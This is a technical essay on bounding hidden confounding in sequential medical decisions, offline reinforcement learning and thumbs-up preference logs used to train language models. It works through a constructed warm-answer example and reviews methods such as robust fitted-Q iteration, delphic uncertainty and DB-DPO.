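Job training involves one decision per person, but a doctor treating a patient in intensive care makes a series of decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) shows how confounding can build up over such a series.

In a medical version of their example, half of all patients have a hidden trait that makes them recover, the other half do not recover, and treatment has no effect. At each step, doctors treat patients with the trait with probability 2/3 and the others with probability 1/3. This corresponds to $\Lambda = 2$, or $\Gamma = 4$ on Rosenbaum's scale. After one decision, 67% of the treated patients recover. Among patients treated every time, 97% recover after five decisions and 99.9% after ten. An analyst would conclude that constant treatment almost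 guarantees recovery, although the true rate under any policy is 50%.

The odds of recovery among constantly treated patients double with each decision, which is the exponential growth Namkoong and colleagues warn about. The error in the recovery rate levels off near 50 percentage points only because a rate cannot exceed 100%.

Namkoong and colleagues therefore consider cases in which a hidden factor affects only one decision, at a known step. In sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, doctors may base the first decision about antibiotics on unrecorded conditions, then follow a standard protocol based on recorded measurements. They simulated this with a true $\Gamma$ of 5. Their bounds showed that giving antibiotics at the start was the better policy for any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6. A simpler bound, which multiplies or divides each patient's result by $\Gamma$, supported that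 conclusion only up to 1.75. Because both methods start from the same assumption, the difference shows that a loose bound can understate how much hidden confounding a conclusion can withstand.

Their method works only if a single decision is confounded. They note that even two to five confounded decisions would need a different approach, because the optimization problem would no longer be convex.

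### Confounders without memory

Another approach allows a hidden factor at every step but assumes it is memoryless. This means that earlier states, actions and hidden factors give no further information about the current hidden factor once an analyst knows the current recorded state. An accident during treatment could satisfy this assumption, but a patient's income usually would not, because it persists and the medical record seldom reflects it fully.

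In *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) bound the error from below and above. For an episode of $H$ decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1, they construct two worlds in which the same new policy earns totals that differ by $2\varepsilon H$. The two worlds produce identical data, so no method can tell them apart. Here $\varepsilon$ measures the strength of the confounding, and when it is small, the sensitivity limit exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. With unlimited data, the error of a standard method is at most of order $\varepsilon H^2$ for small $\varepsilon$. The worst-case error from confounding without memory therefore grows with the length of the episode, but not exponentially.

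Hidden factors with memory can cause serious errors even if past decisions did not depend on them ($\Lambda = 1$). Kausik and colleagues prove that the standard method's error can then be of order $H$, the same order as the largest possible total reward. The records lack information needed to predict what happens next, and a limit on the confounder's influence over decisions does not supply it. A factor that stays fixed for the whole episode is more manageable, because the analyst may be able to group episodes by how they unfold and estimate each group separately.

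Bruns-Smith and Zhou offer a way to test whether hidden factors are memoryless. Under some technical conditions, this holds exactly when earlier recorded history does not improve predictions of the next state from the current state and action, or of the next action from the current state. An analyst can check this by adding earlier states to the predictions. If they help, the analyst can include some of that history in the state, although this leaves fewer comparable cases. If a hidden trait persists indefinitely, the analyst needs better records or a different method. Because the test detects only memory, it would miss a strong confounder that is drawn independently at each step.

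### Robust fitted-Q iteration

Bruns-Smith and Zhou then find a cautious policy by working backward from the last decision. Ordinary fitted-Q iteration estimates $Q(s,a)$, the average total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterward. At each step it adds the immediate reward to the best estimated value of the next state, and fits the average of that sum. The robust version replaces the average with

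$$\alpha\cdot(\text{average}) + (1-\alpha)\cdot\big(\text{average of the lowest } \tfrac{1}{1+\Lambda}\text{ share}\big), \qquad \alpha = \pi_b(a\mid s) + \frac{1-\pi_b(a\mid s)}{\Lambda}$$

where $\pi_b(a\mid s)$ is how often past decision-makers took the action in that state. Suppose they took it half the time, the average is 10, and the lowest fifth average 2. At $\Lambda = 4$, $\alpha$ is 0.625 and the cautious value is 0.625 × 10 + 0.375 × 2 = 7. An action they always took has $\alpha = 1$ and keeps its value of 10, since no hidden factor could have influenced that decision.

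The calculation requires an estimate of the cutoff for the lowest results, and errors in that estimate can spread backward through the steps. Bruns-Smith and Zhou add a correction that makes the result much less sensitive to these errors. In a simulation with four decisions and 25 recorded variables, the correction reduced the mean squared error of the estimated worst-case value from 0.69 to 0.41 at $\Lambda = 2$ and from 433 to 2.7 at $\Lambda = 15$. These figures measure only how accurately the method estimates the worst case, and the true value may be much higher than the worst case.

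They also calculated that, in a simple linear model, the gap between the ordinary and the cautious value is at most proportional to $\log\Lambda$, so raising $\Lambda$ from 2 to 4 adds as much to the limit as raising it from 4 to 8. The number of decisions can matter far more, because the limit grows in proportion to that number if disturbances die out over time, but exponentially if they build up.

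### Penalizing disagreement between possible worlds

In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) train several models of the world instead of choosing a $\Lambda$. Each model is meant to fit the same records but represents the hidden factor differently. For the job-training data, participants' higher earnings might result from the training in one model and from their motivation in another. Both models would fit the recorded earnings but predict different earnings if everyone trained.

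Pace and colleagues call the variance between such predictions delphic uncertainty. Unlike the uncertainty from a small sample, it does not disappear as the data grow. Their method subtracts a multiple of it from the estimated value of each action, so the learned policy tends to avoid actions whose effects depend on the hidden factor.

They tested the method on records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays. To create known confounders, they withheld variables such as age from the learning methods, then used those variables to evaluate the resulting treatment policies. In the table, confounding strength is the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same treatment for patients who differ in the withheld variables. They added the penalty to conservative Q-learning, a standard method. Higher scores are better, and most have a margin of error of about one point.

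| Withheld variables | Confounding strength | Conservative Q-learning | Behavioral cloning | With delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.2 | 65.4 | 67.6 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 67.4 | 64.3 | 66.8 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 59.6 | 61.8 | 65.7 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.4 | 64.7 | 66.5 |
| All 14 | about 200 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The penalty helped when confounding was strong and made little difference when it was weak. But the scores are estimates from the same records, and Pace and colleagues note that those records lack patients' socioeconomic circumstances and parts of their medical history. The evaluation could adjust for the variables the researchers had withheld, but not for those the hospital never recorded.

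The method also provides no guaranteed minimum. A handful of trained models covers only some of the possibilities that fit the data, and if the models all share the same error, they disagree little and the penalty is small. The developer still has to choose how heavily to weight the disagreement, and this weight is harder to interpret than $\Lambda$ because it does not correspond to any stated limit on the confounder.

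## Bounds on hidden confounding for a preference log

The formulas for the job-training records also work for a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with a warm answer in place of training and a thumbs-up in place of a job. The warm-answer log is a convenient test because we built it ourselves and know that warmth has no effect on its ratings.

### The range for the warm-answer log

In that log, 1,000 users received a warm answer and 70% approved. Another 1,000 received a plain answer and 60% approved. An analyst without the style setting cannot tell how the second group would have rated warm answers. At Λ = 1.5, the formula bounds their approval of warm answers between 1 − 1.5 × 0.3 = 55% and 1 − 0.3/1.5 = 80%. This group is half of all users, so if everyone received a warm answer, approval would be between 62.5% and 75%. The same calculation for plain answers gives 50% to 66.7%. The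 effect of warmth is then between 62.5 − 66.7 = −4.2 points and 75 − 50 = +25 points.

| Assumed Λ | Lowest possible effect of warmth | Highest possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10.0 points | +10.0 points |
| 1.2 | +3.7 | +16.5 |
| 4/3 | 0.0 | +20.4 |
| 1.5 | −4.2 | +25.0 |
| 2 | −15.0 | +32.5 |

With 2,000 ratings, chance variation would widen the range in the table by roughly four points at each end. A larger log would reduce this widening but would not change the range itself.

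The sign of the effect stops being certain at Λ = 4/3, the amount of confounding built into the example. Of the 1,300 easily pleased users, 700 received warm answers, so their odds of a warm answer were 7 to 6. The odds for the other 700 users were 3 to 4. The overall odds were even, so the trait shifted them by a factor of at most 4/3. The lowest possible effect at this Λ equals the true effect because being easily pleased completely determines the verdict, which is the worst case the sensitivity model allows.

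An analyst who treated the style setting as the confounder would need Λ = 1.5, since the setting moved the odds from 1:1 to 3:2. Both values are correct. Recording either variable would remove the confounding, but the setting predicts approval less well than the trait does, so it has to influence tone more strongly to produce the same ten-point error.

The same reasoning applies to a log of comparisons. Suppose 10% of users saw a warm answer beside a plain one, and 61% of them chose the warm one. At Λ = 1.5, between 43% and 73% of all users would choose the warm answer if shown both. Once Λ exceeds 1.31, we can no longer be certain that a majority would choose it.

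### An undecided sign as a tie

Preference training needs a winner for each pair, and a range that includes zero doesn't determine which answer wins. Converting the approval rates into Bradley–Terry rewards, as before, gives a reward gap $g$ between −0.18 and 1.10 at Λ = 1.5. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that is warm half the time, training on the lower value would make 14% of the model's answers warm, while training on the upper value would make nearly all of them warm.

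The max-min rule from the job-training case offers one way to choose. With the reference policy as the baseline, a developer would solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g_L\le g\le g_U}\; g\,\big(\pi(\text{warm}) - \tfrac12\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $g_L$ and $g_U$ are the ends of the range. If the range includes zero, the best choice is again to keep the baseline, here the reference policy's tone. If the range excludes zero, the rule uses the end nearest to zero. At Λ = 1.2 that end is 0.16, and the trained model would be warm in 83% of its answers instead of 99%.

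Tie training could approximate this inside ordinary DPO by adding pairs that differ only in tone and choosing each winner at random. Randomizing the winners of the logged pairs would be a mistake, because those answers also differ in accuracy and the evidence about accuracy would be destroyed too.

Moya and colleagues used ties for answers they knew to be equally good, whereas here the developer doesn't know which tone is better. If warmth really raised approval by 25 points, the tie would give up that gain. If the reference policy was already too warm, the tie would leave it that way.

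### Logs in which Λ is 1

The calculation is unnecessary for many preference logs. If a model sampled each answer from the recorded prompt alone, Λ is 1 by design for comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

This holds even when the traits strongly affect the ratings. Li and colleagues argue that preference datasets are entangled with hidden factors such as emotions, social norms, cultural context and individual baselines. These factors can change how a person judges an answer, but under the sampling condition they can't change which answer the person sees, so they are hidden context rather than hidden confounders. Raising Λ to allow for them would widen the range without addressing the problem they cause.

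Transfer and rater bias remain problems at Λ = 1. The medical experts' preference for technical answers would still mislead a developer who applied it to all users, and users who enjoy flattery would still favor flattering answers.

Λ = 1 also applies to the answer as a whole and does not automatically hold for one of its properties, such as tone. Suppose a model's tone is unrelated to who is asking, but its warm answers tend to be more accurate. Accuracy then raises the approval of warm answers, and a simple comparison of tones attributes the increase to warmth. An analyst can correct this in principle, because accuracy can be assessed from the logged text, but only if they think to measure it.

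### Answers, features and tokens

When the sampling condition fails, the analyst has to decide what to count as the treatment. Using the whole answer is a poor choice because the same long text rarely appears twice. If only one user saw an answer, and that user liked it, its logged approval rate is 100%. The formula then gives 100% for everyone else at any Λ, which only shows that one rating is too few for the calculation.

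The alternative is to reduce each answer to a few features, such as tone and length, or to an embedding, a list of numbers that a model uses to represent the text. This loses information, and *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations* (Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) shows when the loss matters. When a platform wants to change the mix of texts it displays, the error from the lost information is the average product of two gaps: how much the full text would improve the prediction of people's responses, and how much it would change the weights that represent the new mix. If either gap is zero, the error is zero.

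An embedding can therefore predict ratings well and still give the wrong effect if the new policy changes something the embedding left out. Preference training is a hard case because it can change any property of the text, even ones nobody meant to change. The result for text as a treatment also assumes that the platform delivered the texts at random, or that their effect is identified in some other way. It bounds only the error from content the embedding leaves out, so hidden user traits would have to be accounted for separately.

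Treating each token (a word or word fragment) as a separate decision makes the bounds nearly useless. If a hidden trait could shift the odds of each token by only 1%, the shifts could multiply to a factor of $1.01^{200} \approx 7.3$ over a 200-token answer. With Λ = 7.3, the effect in the warm-answer log would be between −37 and +49 points, compared with −45 and +55 without any limit on the confounder. If the trait could shift the odds of each token by a factor of 1.5, the total factor would be about $10^{35}$.

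This is the exponential growth that Namkoong and colleagues described for medical decisions. Kausik and colleagues proved slower growth for hidden factors without memory, but their result does not apply to a user's trait, which stays the same from the first token to the last. Using a feature of the whole answer is therefore the only workable treatment of the three, although it loses information.

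### Why the log cannot supply Λ

Jeunen and London proved that a standard check on logged data passes whether or not there is hidden confounding, and the proof takes one line. Let $P(a)$ be how often action $a$ appears in the log, and suppose the analyst uses that frequency as the propensity. For any new policy $\pi$, the average weight is

$$\sum_a P(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{P(a)} = \sum_a \pi(a) = 1$$

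The frequencies cancel, so the average does not depend on how the logging system chose its actions. In the warm-answer log, a policy that is always warm gives each warm answer a weight of 2 and each plain answer a weight of 0, and the average is 1 as required. The estimate of 70% approval is nevertheless five points too high. Computing that error requires the true propensities of 60% and 40%:

$$\frac{540\left(\frac{1}{0.5}-\frac{1}{0.6}\right) + 160\left(\frac{1}{0.5}-\frac{1}{0.4}\right)}{2{,}000} = 0.05$$

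An analyst who had those propensities would not need the check. Dividing an estimate by its average weight is a common way to stabilise it, but this leaves the error in place for the same reason.

Knowledge of how the system works can sometimes limit Λ, even if that information isn't in the log. Suppose a service chooses the tone by coin toss for 90% of its answers, and an unlogged memory determines it for a random 10%. Whatever the memory does, each user's chance of a warm answer is between 45% and 55%. If half of all answers are warm, Λ is at most 0.55/0.45 = 1.22. If users approve 70% of warm answers and 60% of the others, the effect of warmth on approval would then be between +3 and +17 percentage points. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) relates Tan's sensitivity condition to an existing model of this general type, which limits the proportion of confounded cases.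 An engineer who knows how much traffic a personalisation feature handles can choose such a limit better than a statistician who has only the ratings.

A single Λ for every user may also be too crude. *PUID* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, argues that one global bound understates confounding for users with sparse records and overstates it for those with complete ones. In a chat service, a logged-out user's first message leaves little room for hidden personalisation, while a long-standing subscriber's message leaves a lot. If Λ were 1 for half the log and 1.5 for the other half, with the same approval rates in both, the combined range would be about +3 to +17.5 points, which is entirely positive, whereas the range under a uniform Λ of 1.5 includes zero.

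Missing ratings need a separate bound because Λ covers who received an answer, not who rated it. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) limits how much the odds of an outcome can differ between observed and unobserved cases with the same recorded facts. If the odds can differ by at most a factor of 2 and approval among raters is 50%, approval among non-raters is between 33% and 67%.

Bounds for real feedback may need a much larger factor. In the deployed system that Morandi and Viswanathan cite, quality was 34% based on the ratings, while the recovered figure was 83%. If only a few percent of users rated, as they say is usual, the odds of satisfaction were over nine times as high among users who didn't rate as among those who did. A range wide enough to include that case would run from about 5% to 83%. In the earlier example of selective rating, no finite factor would have been enough, because every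 user who didn't rate was dissatisfied.

### The nearest existing work

In their May 2026 survey, Frauen and colleagues list sensitivity analysis of preference data as a research opportunity and call its adaptation to language model evaluation largely open. A search of preprints in early December 2026 found no later paper that applies sensitivity bounds to DPO or to a reward model. Methods in other fields already train against the worst-case confounder within a set limit. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (2026) does this for risk scores, and the Robust Deconfounder, which *PUID* criticises, does it for recommendations.

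The closest use of such bounds on chat logs is in *RAW* (2026), which studies how users react when deployed models refuse a request. For each of 19 comparisons, it reports how strong a hidden confounder would have to be, on Rosenbaum's scale, to change the conclusion. The outcome is whether users carry on, so the study concerns user behavior rather than preference training.

*RAW* also tests for a problem that would affect any feature-based bound. A language model decided which responses counted as refusals, and its mistakes could be related to the outcome. In the warm-answer log, suppose 143 of the 1,000 answers labeled warm were really plain, and all 143 had received a thumbs-up. The true approval rate would then be 557/857 = 65% for warm answers and 743/1,143 = 65% for plain ones. Mislabeling one in seven of the answers labeled warm could account for the whole gap without any hidden trait,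 so the developer would need to check the labels before arguing about Λ.

In February 2026, Lin and colleagues published bounds for language models in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. They ask how much worse a model may perform on new data than an estimate adjusted for observable differences suggests. The error is at most

$$\rho\; C_Y\; C_D\; \sigma\,\nu$$

The data determine $\sigma$, the typical error in predicting the outcome, and $\nu$, which measures the size of the weights. The analyst has to assume the other three. $C_Y$ describes how much the omitted variables would improve the prediction, $C_D$ describes how much they would change the weights, and $\rho$ describes how strongly the two changes are correlated.

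Aradillas Fernández and colleagues use the same decomposition for causal effects, so it can be applied to the warm-answer log, where $\sigma\nu$ is √(0.225 × 4) = 0.95. The ten-point gap could vanish if a hidden trait accounted for 10% of the remaining variation in approval and 10% of the variation in the correct weights. Being easily pleased is a more lopsided case, accounting for all the variation in approval but only about 1% of the variation in the weights. An argument that approval is hard to predict from any single trait can tighten these bounds, whereas Λ alone puts no limit on how well the trait predicts approval.

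Choosing the assumed strength remains difficult. Lin and colleagues trained models against the worst case on two real datasets. Performance on the target data was best at an assumed strength $\rho C_Y C_D$ of about 0.8 for sentences rated by emotional tone, and about 0.06 for hate speech. Beyond those values, more caution made the models worse, so the best setting for emotional tone would have been far too pessimistic for hate speech. They could identify these settings only because they had labels for the target data.

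With such labels, an analyst can also calculate how strong the hidden confounding would have to be to explain the gap. Lin and colleagues did this for GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics, where the shift was from well-known problems to altered versions. The adjusted estimates were too optimistic, and the omitted variables were much stronger when the alterations changed a problem's logic than when they changed surface details such as the numbers.

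None of these experiments involved preference training. But Lin and colleagues point out that their method extends to any objective with a doubly robust form, and DR-CPO, which the same three researchers developed for ratings of texts, has that form. This looks like the most direct way to derive a bound for preference optimization from existing theory.

Under both approaches, the suggested way to choose plausible values is to leave out recorded information, much as Hsu and Small did for Λ. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues delete a whole type of data, such as the photographs in a set of product listings. The equivalent for a chat log would be to delete the conversation history and keep only the last message. This method is informative only if the unrecorded facts resemble the deleted ones, and a user's mood may not resemble anything in the history.

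Other recent work tries to remove the confounding altogether. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) combines datasets from several environments to learn a policy for a new one. It relies on instruments and proxies, which are recorded variables that carry information about the hidden confounder. In a feedback log, a user's ratings of unrelated answers might be a proxy for how easily pleased the user is. An analyst with one log and no proxies cannot use the method. It needs no Λ, but it requires assumptions about how the proxies relate to the confounder and which mechanisms stay the same between environments.

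### What a small trusted sample buys

A small experiment can be more informative than the bounds from a log of any size. Suppose a service assigns the tone by coin toss and obtains a rating from every user. With approval near 65%, an experiment on $n$ users has a 95% margin of error of about $1.87/\sqrt{n}$. About 160 users give an interval as narrow as the range at Λ = 1.5, and about 850 give one as narrow as the range at Λ = 1.2. With 1,400 users the margin is five percentage points, and the estimate requires no assumption about hidden traits. *Cross-Head Attention Uplift Network with Inverse Propensity Score under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) accordingly treats sensitivity analysis as an option for analysts who have no experiment, instrument or proxy.

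These numbers are for one feature averaged over all users. A preference model has to learn about many features in many contexts, and a few hundred ratings won't cover them. In practice, the problem is therefore how to use a small trusted dataset to correct a large biased one.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* gives a method for DPO called DB-DPO. An AI judge labels a large set of pairs, and a small set has trusted labels. The judge labels the small set too, which shows how its mistakes change the loss. The method subtracts that change:

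$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{judge}}(\text{large set}) - \big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{judge}}(\text{small set}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{trusted}}(\text{small set})\big]$$

If different models wrote the answers in the two sets, reweighting makes the small set resemble the large one. DR-CPO applies the same idea, using an experiment to measure the errors of an outcome model.

The researchers tested the method on summaries, using a judge they had adjusted to favor longer ones. This judge agreed with the trusted labels 63% of the time. The table shows the percentage of the trained model's summaries that beat the reference summaries. Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied the trusted labels and judged the results. GPT-6 Luna also judged the results but had no part in the training.

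| Share of pairs with trusted labels | Ordinary DPO, Haiku | DB-DPO, Haiku | Ordinary DPO, GPT | DB-DPO, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| 10% | 67.9 | 73.4 | 70.3 | 72.5 |
| 20% | 71.8 | 74.6 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| 30% | 72.5 | 76.3 | 72.9 | 74.8 |

Ordinary DPO used the same mixture of judge labels and trusted labels without a correction. With trusted labels for every pair, it scored 81.6 with Haiku and 77.2 with GPT. The correction recovered part of the loss, and with trusted labels for 10% of pairs it did about as well as ordinary DPO with three times as many. At 5%, or about 740 pairs, the gain measured with GPT was well within the margin of error, which was about one point. The margins don't include variation between training runs. Because a language model stood in for people, the experiment tests the statistics of the correction but not whether it recovers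 what people want.

The method needs a change before it can be used on a confounded log. A developer can ask an AI judge to label the trusted pairs, but can't ask the users who produced the log, with their moods and memories, to label them. A reward model trained on the log could label them instead. For the warm-answer log, this model would choose the warm answer in 61% of pairs. If randomly chosen raters chose it in 50% of otherwise similar pairs, the correction would be equivalent to training on a win rate of 61 − (61 − 50) = 50%, which removes the warm answer's false advantage.

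The trusted sample must be free of the bias it is meant to correct. Volunteers who click a thumb would reintroduce selective rating, because they choose which responses to rate. Paid annotators may differ from the service's users, so a correction based on their ratings may not transfer. If the annotators share the users' taste for flattery, the corrected model will still learn to favor it.

When the missing information is silent users' ratings, the developer can also choose whom to ask. Mansouri shows that a developer with a fixed budget does best by starting with the cases where asking removes the most uncertainty per unit of cost. If costs and stakes are equal, these are the cases where observed approval is near 50%. If silent users' odds of approval could be anywhere from half to twice the observed odds, the possible range for their approval rate is 33 points wide when observed approval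 is 50%, but only 7 points wide when it is 95%.

Mansouri tested this on loans with known repayments by hiding some of the outcomes. Revealing about 16% of them in the best order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about the largest prediction errors, compared with 16% for a random selection. This comparison understates the value of random selection because the calculation keeps the original limits for every case that is still hidden. A random sample of silent users is representative of the rest, so an analyst can use it to estimate the others' approval directly and drop the limits, leaving only sampling error.

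An experiment can also provide a benchmark for Λ, as the lottery did for job training. Suppose an experiment with 2,000 users puts the effect of warmth between −4 and +4 points, while a very large log shows the same 70% and 60% as before. The two results are compatible only if Λ is at least about 1.2. The developer no longer needs Λ for tone, because the experiment has measured that effect. This minimum might still be a starting point for length or formatting, where no experiment exists, but the hidden factors that influence those features could be stronger.
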